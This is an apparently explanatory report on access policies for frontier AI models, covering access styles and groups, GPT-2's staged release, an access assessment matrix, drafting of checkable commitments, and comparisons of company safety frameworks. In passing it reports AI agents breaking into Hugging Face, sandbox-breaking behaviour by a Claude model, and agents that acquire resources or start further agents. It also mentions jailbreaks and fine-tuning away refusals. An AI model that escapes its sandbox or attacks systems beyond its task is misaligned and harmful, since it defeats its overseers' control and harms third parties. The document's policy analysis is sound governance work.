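# Responsible access commitments for frontier AI models: what companies could promise, what they already promise, and how to check it

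## The choices a company makes about access to a model

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is software that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts step by step. The weights are kept in an ordinary file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and change it. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

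After training a model, a company has to decide who may use it, in what form and under which conditions. It can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through a chat interface in a browser or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive outputs. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer supplies. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, but the company keeps the changed weights. The company can also publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, in which case the model has open weights.

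Most companies use safeguards such as training, filters and account monitoring to stop a model from helping with prohibited uses. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. A company's safety framework is its published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A system card is the company's report on a single model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model.

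### Aspect, style and group

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, divide an access decision into three parts. The company chooses a model aspect, which may be the weights, code, training data or outputs. It chooses an access style, meaning the permissions and restrictions that come with that aspect. Access styles include sampling (sending inputs and reading what comes back), inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. It also chooses an access group, a class of people or organizations that it treats alike, such as its own staff, governments, trusted auditors, researchers or the public. Some combinations don't make sense, such as fine-tuning a training dataset. Kembery and colleagues expect future models to bring new access styles.

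Everyday labels combine aspect and style. "Downloaded weights", for example, names both a part of the model and what the holder can do with it. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, use such combined labels as their access styles. They call the full set of styles that a company grants to all groups for one model an "access regime". In their example, a company shares the weights with a government AI safety institute, offers trusted researchers fine-tuning through an API, and gives everyone else a chat window.

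Access regimes in actual use are more complicated. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes further arrangements, and BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* lists the cloud services that offer Fable.

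| Access group | What the group can use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All users | Fable 5.2, on Anthropic's own platforms and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Filters block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research; a different Claude model answers instead |
| Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards in those fields | Admission to a verification program |
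| Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan | Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities | No admission to the cybersecurity program needed |
| UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design | The underlying model, before release | Testing |

How strictly a company sets its safeguards affects access as much as its choice of interface does. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1, with falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before.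 If so, the public gained wider access even though the group of users and the interface stayed the same.

The labels "open" and "closed" don't capture these differences. None of the four groups can download the weights, so by the usual test the model is closed to all of them, yet a security firm with Mythos can do very different things from a subscriber whose request triggers a filter. The word "open" is also imprecise. Kembery and colleagues point out that people have applied "open source" to many different access regimes, and that the term may have little to do with open-source software as programmers know it. The styles of access also overlap, because a user with one kind can sometimes extract information about a part of the model that the company meant to withhold. Researchers have recovered parts of a commercial model just by querying it.

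### Too loose and too tight

A company can make access too loose or too tight. Access that is too loose makes misuse easier, partly because fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. Kembery and colleagues also expect that some future models will resist attacks through one access style but not another. Once people can download a model, they can share it worldwide and use it unmonitored, so the developer and the authorities can no longer tell who is using it or for what. Openness can therefore leave the public knowing less about how people use AI.

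The most serious problem with loose access is that some of it is irreversible. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains this by noting that a model is both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. A company that offers the tool through its own servers can monitor how customers use it, limit the number of requests, change the rules and close accounts. Once it hands over the file, it can do none of this, and it cannot take the file back or stop the recipient from passing it on.

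Shevlane doubts that a developer can share just enough information to permit the good uses of a model but not the harmful ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. They worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model produced nothing unless users found substitute code online, which gave them a complete working chatbot.

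Access through an API is only partly reversible, though much more so than releasing a model for download. Closing a customer's account does not undo an attack the customer has already carried out. A customer can also save the model's outputs and train a new model on them, a practice known as distillation.

The harms of tight access are easier to overlook because they consist of things that do not happen. Safety researchers who cannot get deep enough access to a model do their work later or not at all, and some useful applications are never built. Kembery and colleagues mention fine-tuning for languages with little training data. A company that withholds it burdens speakers of those languages more than speakers of English. Tight access also leaves decisions about a powerful technology to a small number of people. A company can open up access later, but that only partly corrects the mistake.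 If present models are fairly safe and later ones are not, the time for safety research is now, and later access cannot make up for the years lost.

*OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, from The Vanguard USA, cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers object to the limits on the defenders' tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program. They say attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed while defenders wait for permission. The objection is convincing only if those open-weight models can do what the restricted model does. That is a factual question, and the answer changes with every release.

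Shevlane partly answers the concern about concentration of power. A person who downloads a model can use it as they like but gains no say over how others use it, so wide distribution does not by itself make control democratic. He adds that many AI tools mostly help those who already have authority, just as selling handcuffs to the public would not give everyone the power of arrest. These points weaken the case that open weights equalize power, but they do not show that a company will choose well when it decides alone. Shevlane accepts that governments or independent bodies may have to set the rules.

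Nobody has measured well how large either error is, and Kembery and colleagues concede that the literature on access rests mostly on theoretical risks and benefits. The argument still supports requiring much better evidence before a company publishes weights than before it opens an API, which it can close again. Kembery and Reed accordingly advise special caution with any style of access that a company could not later withdraw.

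### From GPT-2 to access policies

The modern debate began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but was tiny by present standards. OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious applications, and published a much smaller version instead. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai, made a case for release because its author thought that side had so far had little thoughtful input. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

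OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version after nine months. It paused between releases to leave time for studying the smaller models before releasing larger ones. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, so GPT-2 already had distinct access groups. OpenAI had not fixed the procedure in advance. MIT Technology Review dates the change from withholding to "staged release" to May, three months after the first announcement.

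It is hard to say whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse, which it attributed to press coverage of its announcement, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would miss states and sophisticated criminals. The finding could equally mean that caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Meanwhile, students working independently in Munich and at Brown University replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group published a similar model. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work because motivated people could rebuild what it withheld.

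Three years later, Shevlane argued that staging by size was too crude, because the small versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not just the risky things, and because nothing stopped users from modifying them. Under what he called structured access, the developer controls both how people use a model and whether they can alter or reproduce it. His example was GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because every request passed through its servers.

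Irene Solaiman, who was lead author on the GPT-2 report, had moved by 2023 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the options from fully closed, through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access, to fully open, where even the training data is public. Solaiman treats gating, which means selecting who gets access, as a separate choice. A company can gate a chat window or a download, although the gate on a download is unreliable. She also records that Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted service and then as weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

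Kembery and colleagues found scales like this one helpful, but objected that they imply each step from closed to open adds risk and usefulness in equal measure for every model and every purpose. They knew of no reason to believe that. Kembery and Reed then examined how companies choose among the options, and in 2024 they criticized the choices as ad hoc and opaque. Meta's chief executive, for instance, had said that the company would stop open-sourcing its models if their capabilities changed in kind and release no longer felt responsible, but Kembery and Reed could find no statement of how Meta would judge this. They proposed that every frontier company add a Responsible Access Policy to its safety framework, publicly promising to decide access by a stated procedure. To make the results easy to read, they designed an access assessment matrix, a table with access groups as rows and access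 styles as columns. Each cell records whether the evidence supports giving that group that style of access, counts against it, or is inconclusive.

The proposal became practically relevant in 2026, when companies began to sell models whose skill in finding and exploiting software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 would go only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while the public got the same underlying model with riskier requests diverted to a weaker one. OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, four days before Mythos 5.2. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first restricted the model to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned that the model could supercharge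 cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, a step above "High", according to BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?*. The worry about GPT-2 had been fake news, and OpenAI had been unsure how to describe the danger. By the time of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI had researchers using the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

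## What a company would commit to

A Responsible Access Policy (RAP), as Kembery and Reed proposed it, combines general commitments that apply to every model with a specified procedure for making each decision. Kembery and Reed describe what the clauses should cover but do not draft them, so a company that adopted a RAP would have to decide most of the wording itself.

### The clauses

Under the general commitments, the company grants a style of access only if there is a safety case for it, meaning a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants to open access. For example, the company has to show that offering fine-tuning to researchers is safe enough before it does so. The company also promises to evaluate each style of access with particular groups in mind, because testing the chat window reveals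 little about what a skilled team could do with a fine-tuning API. It will also review its decisions, including refusals, as uses and technology change.

A safety-case rule can only block access. In their summary, Kembery and Reed add that a company should both provide and withhold access according to its procedure, but they don't say whether a group is entitled to access once the evidence supports granting it. A company could keep every general commitment while giving outsiders only a chat window.

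The specified procedure begins with detailed evaluation protocols, including significance levels. In statistics, a significance level is the chance of a false positive that a tester is willing to accept, set before seeing the data. Kembery and Reed don't define the term for access decisions or suggest numbers, but a company that similarly decides beforehand how strong the evidence must be will find it harder to relax that standard after an unwelcome result.

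Next the company assesses what each group wants from the model, how much skill, time and money the group can put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and how a decision either way would affect the group. The company needs to update these profiles regularly because prompting skills improve and helpful tools spread online.

In the last part of the procedure, the company explains how it uses its findings in the decision and identifies the groups accountable for the result. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible practices published just before the first AI Safety Summit, goes further and suggests that named individuals be accountable for key decisions. Naming individuals is better because the members of a group can each blame the others.

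### The access assessment matrix

Kembery and Reed's matrix pairs each of four access groups with each of four access styles. The entries in their example are hypothetical, and the table below also uses invented entries, for an imaginary model that is good at finding software flaws.

| Access group | Chat interface | Sampling API | Fine-tuning API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Supported | Supported | Supported | Inconclusive |
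| Trusted auditors and partners | Supported | Supported | Supported | Counts against |
| Research community | Supported | Supported | Inconclusive | Counts against |
| General public | Supported | Inconclusive | Counts against | Counts against |

"Supported" requires strong evidence that the access would be both safe and highly beneficial, while "counts against" requires only that the risks may outweigh the benefits. Access that is safe but only mildly useful fits none of the three verdicts, so a company would have to decide how to classify it.

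To fill the cell for researchers and fine-tuning, the company tests how the model behaves after fine-tuning, for example whether it still refuses harmful requests. It considers what researchers would use fine-tuning for, and what harm someone admitted as a researcher could do with it. It compares the evidence with the level it set in advance and enters a verdict. If the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial in which the group uses the model through a secure, closely monitored API. No such trial is possible in the right-hand column, because a download cannot be undone.

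The company also needs a default rule for inconclusive cells, because a cell can stay inconclusive for a long time. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he recalls that Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a well-funded developer can stay in this position for nine months, the default rule will determine many access decisions.

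The safety-case commitment implies that the default is to refuse access. Kembery and Reed do not say this explicitly, but Toh and Jain (2026) do in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They sort AI systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work, with tighter access at each step. A system not yet shown to be safe gets the narrowest access its tier permits, or moves provisionally to the next, stricter tier until the developer supplies the evidence.

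Toh and Jain also consider how independently a system acts, which Kembery and Reed's 2024 matrix leaves out. At the lowest of their five levels, a system only answers prompts. In the middle, it carries out plans in several steps and stops at checkpoints for human approval. At the highest, it can acquire resources, start further agents or change how it is deployed. Kembery and Reed foresaw that agents might change what each style of access makes possible, but their matrix has a single column for chat, whether or not the model can browse the web and run code. A company using the matrix today would have to split that column.

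Two careful people could also disagree about whether evidence is "strong". A later matrix shows how to narrow the disagreement by stating a rule for each rating. It comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, and rates each type of access for each security risk. A risk is high if the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. It is medium if the access meaningfully helps the attack, and low if the contribution is indirect or limited. Under these rules, permission to read a model's internals rates high for theft of the model, while permission to send it queries rates medium for theft and high for jailbreaks. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they cover only outside evaluators of closed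 models. They also rate only risks, so a RAP would still need a comparable rule for benefits.

### Documents and timetable

Kembery and Reed ask for three documents about the policy: a long internal version, a medium-length online summary and a short memo for government decision-makers. For a particular decision, such as opening fine-tuning to the public, they suggest a long report and a short public document in the style of a model card (a brief factsheet about a model). The long report would cover the evaluations, the risks and benefits, the possible implications and the circumstances in which the company would decide differently. Those circumstances are the most useful item for a group that the company has turned down, because the group can use them to work out what evidence to gather.

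Keeping the full policy inside the company weakens this plan, because outsiders cannot tell whether the company met a threshold or deadline that the public summary omits. A company that wants public credit for a clause has to publish it.

Kembery and colleagues propose three stages. Within six months, companies should include different access styles in their safety evaluations, describe the limitations and their plans for reducing risk, and promise to provide certain styles only if "an appropriate decision channel" has judged them low-risk. Within 12 months, they should publish a comprehensive policy with criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing at all. From 18 months onwards, they should support research into the effects of access regimes, and consider funding it. This order leaves a gap of half a year in which the decision channel would be applying criteria that nobody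 outside had seen. The paper appeared in late 2024, so even the last stage fell due around the middle of 2026.

### What makes a clause checkable

Kembery and Reed want definitions precise enough that outside watchdogs can tell when a company departs from its procedure. The UK government document sets a similar standard for risk thresholds: observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed one. For a whole clause to meet this standard, it needs five parts.

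| Part | Question it answers | Wording that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event creates the duty? | "If risks become significant" |
| Actor | Who has to act? | "An appropriate decision channel" |
| Action | What exactly must that person do? | "May limit access" |
| Deadline | By when? | "In due course" |
| Record | What document shows that it happened? | No mention of one |

Kembery and Reed's example of a vague promise came from OpenAI's safety framework, which in 2024 mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. The illustration below starts with an invented sentence of that type, "Access may be limited to trusted parties", and fixes it one part at a time.

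1. **Trigger.** Nothing in the sentence ever makes it apply. The company adds an event that a test can detect: the model writes a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a program on a published list.
2. **Actor.** The sentence has nobody in it who does the limiting. The company gives the duty to its chief safety officer.
3. **Action.** "May" becomes "must", and both "limited" and "trusted parties" need definitions. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) offers usable terms for the former: to restrict a model is to allow fewer uses, to suspend it is to stop all use for a time, and to retire it is to end use for good. The company chooses "restrict" and lists the conditions that a trusted party has to meet.
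4. **Deadline.** The officer has three working days from the test result, and must act before any wider release.
5. **Record.** The officer makes a dated entry in a public register.

The repaired clause is much longer:

For example, a company could commit to restricting access if a model writes a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw in any program on the published list, whether in the company's tests or an outside evaluator's. The chief safety officer would have to limit unfiltered cybersecurity use of that model to trusted parties within three working days and before any wider release. A trusted party would be a registered organization that has proved its identity, maintains or defends software on the list, and has not lost access for misuse in the past two years. Within 14 days, the officer would have to enter the test result, the decision, and the numbers of applicants admitted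 and refused in a public register.

A clause can pass this test and still be a bad rule, because the trigger may be set too high or the list of programs may be too short. The clause also gives the company a reason not to run the test it relies on, so a companion clause must require that test before every release. According to the UK government document, no set of observations chosen in advance is likely to catch every risk reliably, so assessors may also consider other evidence, such as surprising results in exploratory work or expert forecasts. The illustration could similarly allow the officer to restrict access on other grounds, provided that the register gives the reasons so outsiders can see how the officer used this discretion.

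### Appeals, conflicts of interest and staff

Kembery and Reed want governments and researchers to be able to contest access policies openly, and Kembery and colleagues ask governments to consider how to help people who lose access. Neither paper gives a refused applicant a way to challenge the refusal. In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast write that organizations left out of an opaque program have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. A basic appeals clause would require the company to give a reason and to have someone who took no part in the refusal review the case by a fixed date. If the full reason would reveal how the company detects fraud, the company could give the applicant a general category and show the full reason only to the reviewer.

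On conflicts of interest, Kembery and colleagues rightly ask how to structure decisions so that they withstand duties to shareholders or the pressure of a race, but they list this as an open problem. Access decisions raise a further conflict that the 2024 papers barely discuss. A company that sells its own security product, as Anthropic does with Claude Security, may have to decide whether to grant access to rival vendors. Garg and colleagues warn more generally that giving a powerful model to only some firms in a sector can distort competition there.

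Some remedies would be easy to adopt. The UK government document suggests separating roles within risk management, and a RAP could apply this by denying sales staff a vote on access and making decision-makers declare any stake in an applicant. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) propose that the board approve any model above a certain capability level before the company deploys it, which they consider a simple way to increase accountability. Board approval would not remove the conflict, since directors have duties to shareholders too, but it would prevent the board from claiming that it did not know about the deployment.

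The matrix also lacks a row for the company's own staff, who normally use a model before anyone else does. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson complain that researchers have neglected this group. According to the UK government document, a company might need to have security controls in place for some models even before internal use.

According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic believed that its security standard was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access to the weights from stealing them, while others thought it did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one even without some of the measures it had prioritized. A company that had written separate rows for staff who can read the weights and staff who can only use the model would have had to settle this question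 at the start. Each of those permissions should also have an end date. Hurel and colleagues list access that remains active after its authorized period as a risk with outside evaluators, and the same risk arises just as easily when an employee changes jobs within the company.

### Reasons to commit in advance

Commercial pressure is the main reason to set rules early. Kembery and Reed point out that a looser access regime may bring in paying customers even if it also makes malicious actors more capable. A company that writes its access criteria before a launch doesn't yet know which customer they will disappoint or how much revenue they will cost.

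There is some evidence that such promises change behaviour. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like its RSP, Anthropic would have made its models less resistant to jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. The work required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Others had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners serving the models applied the same filters. The policy gave all of them the same stated goal, and one officer followed the decisions across the company.

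This is Karnofsky's judgement as an insider who helped devise such policies in 2023, and he has no comparison company to test it against. He is also unsure that this goal deserved all the effort it received. But he explains that companies dislike the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they have published, which is plausible and doesn't depend on the promise being enforceable.

Predictability matters most to those who depend on access. BSA, a software industry association, argues in *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* (2026) that informal, case-by-case arrangements will not scale as capabilities advance and spread. It wants a single voluntary process with defined roles, criteria and procedures. Every case would go through the same process, though results could differ a little.

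The Aspen Digital paper gives a further reason. No company knows all the software and hardware that communications networks, power systems and banks rely on, so a company that picks recipients ad hoc may leave out whole sectors. The paper asks any public framework to answer five questions:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do they get access?
- Who coordinates the process?
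- Who defines the rules?

The second question adds to the RAP, in which only the company makes promises. Garg and colleagues propose that recipients handle the model securely, test it in a structured way and share what they learn. BSA's members and Comcast could all gain from early access, which is a reason to be cautious about their views on who should get it first. That interest does not weaken their complaint that applicants cannot plan around unwritten criteria.

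Outsiders can also hold a company to a published rule, and Kembery and Reed add that such a rule helps governments judge how well self-regulation works. But governments can make the rule harder to write. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticizes the secrecy of a US framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. As long as the framework's terms are secret, a participating company cannot publish a complete row for governments in its matrix.

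### Stale rules, impostors and rewritten promises

Rules about AI become outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the company's announcement of its revised framework, notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the original in September 2023, whereas they now browse the web, run code and operate computers. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise gets in the way of doing the right thing. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may comply with it literally but ignore its purpose, and the safety specialists who do much of the compliance work have less time for more important problems.

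Rigid rules can also distort the evidence they depend on. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its earlier framework gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability level, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. An access matrix has the same weakness. A verdict of "counts against" may rule out a product, so whoever fills in the cell will feel pressure to find the evidence inconclusive, and whoever writes the default rule will feel pressure to allow the product when the evidence is inconclusive.

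These objections apply much more to capability thresholds, which depend on forecasts, than to duties to name a decision-maker, test before release and publish the reasons. Anthropic's framework is consistent with this. Its 2023 version provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, and every later revision kept the post, but the February 2026 revision dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. One company is weak evidence, and procedural duties may last partly because they demand so little. Still, a company could reasonably make firm commitments on procedure and leave its thresholds easier to revise.

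Published criteria might also help impostors. Garg and colleagues answer with the example of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers follow public rules to report software flaws privately and give the maker time to fix them. Similarly, a company can publish its conditions for admission while keeping its methods of detecting false applications private. Some risk remains, because a fraudster can still learn from the conditions which documents to forge.

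Keeping the criteria secret would not stop attackers who take over an organization that the company has already admitted. Hurel and colleagues cite a case reported in August 2025, in which thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data without having to apply for access.

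The most serious objection is that a company can rewrite its own promise. Anthropic had always been able to revise its framework, and a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors did not maintain similar ones. But many readers took the pause commitment as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He does not think every loosening is dishonourable and wants people to judge changes on their merits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made the commitments. A promise that depends on the convictions of a company's current leaders will not last after they leave, because new staff can sincerely believe that their predecessors promised too much.

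Williams and Freund first viewed the revision negatively but became more positive. They think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow, although they worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own. Their conclusion is reasonable for a promise to pause, because a developer that pauses may fall behind its competitors. It is less persuasive for a promise to record who made an access decision and why, which a company can keep whatever its competitors do.

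Kembery and Reed would have the company review its decisions and procedure, but they set no rules for amending the policy. Karnofsky offers a sensible aim: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons." A company could tighten access at once and explain afterwards, since delay might be dangerous. To loosen a rule, it would publish the old and new wording side by side, explain the change publicly, wait for a fixed period, and get the board's approval. The new wording would not apply to models already under assessment, so the company could not change a threshold because a model had failed it. Changes to the amendment clause would have to follow the same process, because otherwise the board could delete the clause first and then loosen the other rules without it.

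## What published safety frameworks say about access

In 2024, Kembery and Reed found that only Anthropic's safety framework included access controls and a tiered access system. OpenAI's framework did not define its trusted parties. It was still in beta at the time, and OpenAI (2023) had introduced that version as a "living document".

Many more companies have published frameworks since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve in its December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all twelve include deployment mitigations, which it defines as measures on access or on the model itself that prevent unauthorized use of dangerous capabilities. A company that only trains its model to refuse would meet that definition, so the twelve companies do not necessarily all have access policies. METR sorts the contents of the frameworks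 under nine headings. Two cover the conditions for halting deployment and for halting development, but none is dedicated to defining trusted users, widening access or publishing weights.

### Editions and operative words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. In November, the company was considering another update to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April.

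Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, appears to be still in force. OpenAI's own agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 18 August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. As of 10 November, the latest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about GPT-6 Cyber and a tool for stopping AI workloads, not a new framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards from training to deployment.

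In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The table below draws on these editions and METR's survey. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe the editions that METR surveyed in December 2025. The last two columns also describe the surveyed editions, unless otherwise noted.

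| Framework | What triggers stricter measures | Operative words | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | One of four capability thresholds | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (on its recommendations for the whole industry) | Yes in version 2.2; since 3.0, a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Same as for deployment |
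| OpenAI, version 2 | A High or Critical capability | No deployment at High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A Critical Capability Level | Models at this level "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigations | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | A moderate, high or critical risk level | "we will stop development" if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Yes | Yes |
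| Microsoft | A low, medium, high or critical risk level | Ratings are for "informing decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | A Critical Capability Threshold | "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Yes | Silent |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Yes | Silent |

Meta uses the firmest verb, but it has to act only once it has concluded that it cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon has to act when a model crosses a threshold, but it can choose what counts as appropriate. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, which should make its thresholds the easiest for an outsider to check. Much of that advantage is lost because xAI says only that it "may" use its procedures, so it could leave them unused without contradicting that statement.

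The smaller developers vary more. NVIDIA bases a model's risk category on its capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, which accounts for the context of use more directly than a capability threshold does. Cohere has no capability thresholds and concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, calls for "strict, proactive measures" if a model could facilitate biological or cyber threats. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying a frontier model. METR found that Magic's policy has conditions for halting development but not deployment, while the policy of Naver, a South Korean company, has conditions for halting deployment but not development.

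### How thresholds treat the form of access

Kembery and Reed complained in 2024 that many frameworks ignored how a model's risk category might depend on how people access it. That is still largely true. METR quotes the biological-weapons thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and none of them depends on whether people use the model in a chat window, fine-tune it or download it. OpenAI comes closest, because a model can reach its Critical level if someone can connect it to laboratory equipment and have it complete the synthesis of a biological threat without human help.

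The lowest level in Microsoft's framework shows why one rating for all types of access can mislead. A model rates low for weapons of mass destruction if it does not respond to queries about such attacks, or responds only with public information. In a chat window, a trained refusal would be enough for that rating, but a customer with a fine-tuning API might be able to train the refusal away. METR found that seven companies' frameworks, including Microsoft's, express an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. If Microsoft's testers fine-tune the model, they should discover any capabilities the refusal hid and rate the model higher. But Microsoft could not tell from that higher rating whether it could safely offer the model through a chat window alone.

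The thresholds in these frameworks distinguish between types of user, but only among attackers. Anthropic asks whether a model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft distinguishes experts with doctorates from people with moderate skills. Meta describes small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors, well-resourced groups of high-skill actors, and groups with extensive resources. These descriptions resemble the user profiles that Kembery and Reed wanted. To use them in an access matrix, a company would also have to judge how likely each type of attacker is to gain access as a customer, a researcher or a member of the public.

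The companies also measure added danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has the tools that were available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline in its threshold for novel weapons. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

This difference affects access decisions after a competitor publishes a model. Under a fixed baseline, a rival's capable new open-weight model leaves a company's rating of its own model unchanged. Under Meta's test, the rating could fall, because attackers could already do the same thing with the rival's model. Meta's approach better reflects how much harm a release would add. Its weakness is that several companies could each find that a slightly more capable model adds little harm, publish it, and together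 add a great deal.

### Trusted users, then and now

Kembery and Reed singled out Anthropic's framework, whose October 2024 version varied safeguards by access group. For general access to a sufficiently dangerous model, Anthropic had to put the safeguards through intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break them. For internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", it could instead combine access controls with monitoring.

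Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) describes the tiered access system in a plan that the company also published in October 2024. Anthropic would evaluate potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. It could then relax the standard safeguards for those who passed, since the vetting would compensate for the weaker filters. These two criteria briefly answered the question that OpenAI's framework left open. The plan was the best example available in 2024, but it was partly a description of intentions, because Anthropic labelled all of it non-binding.

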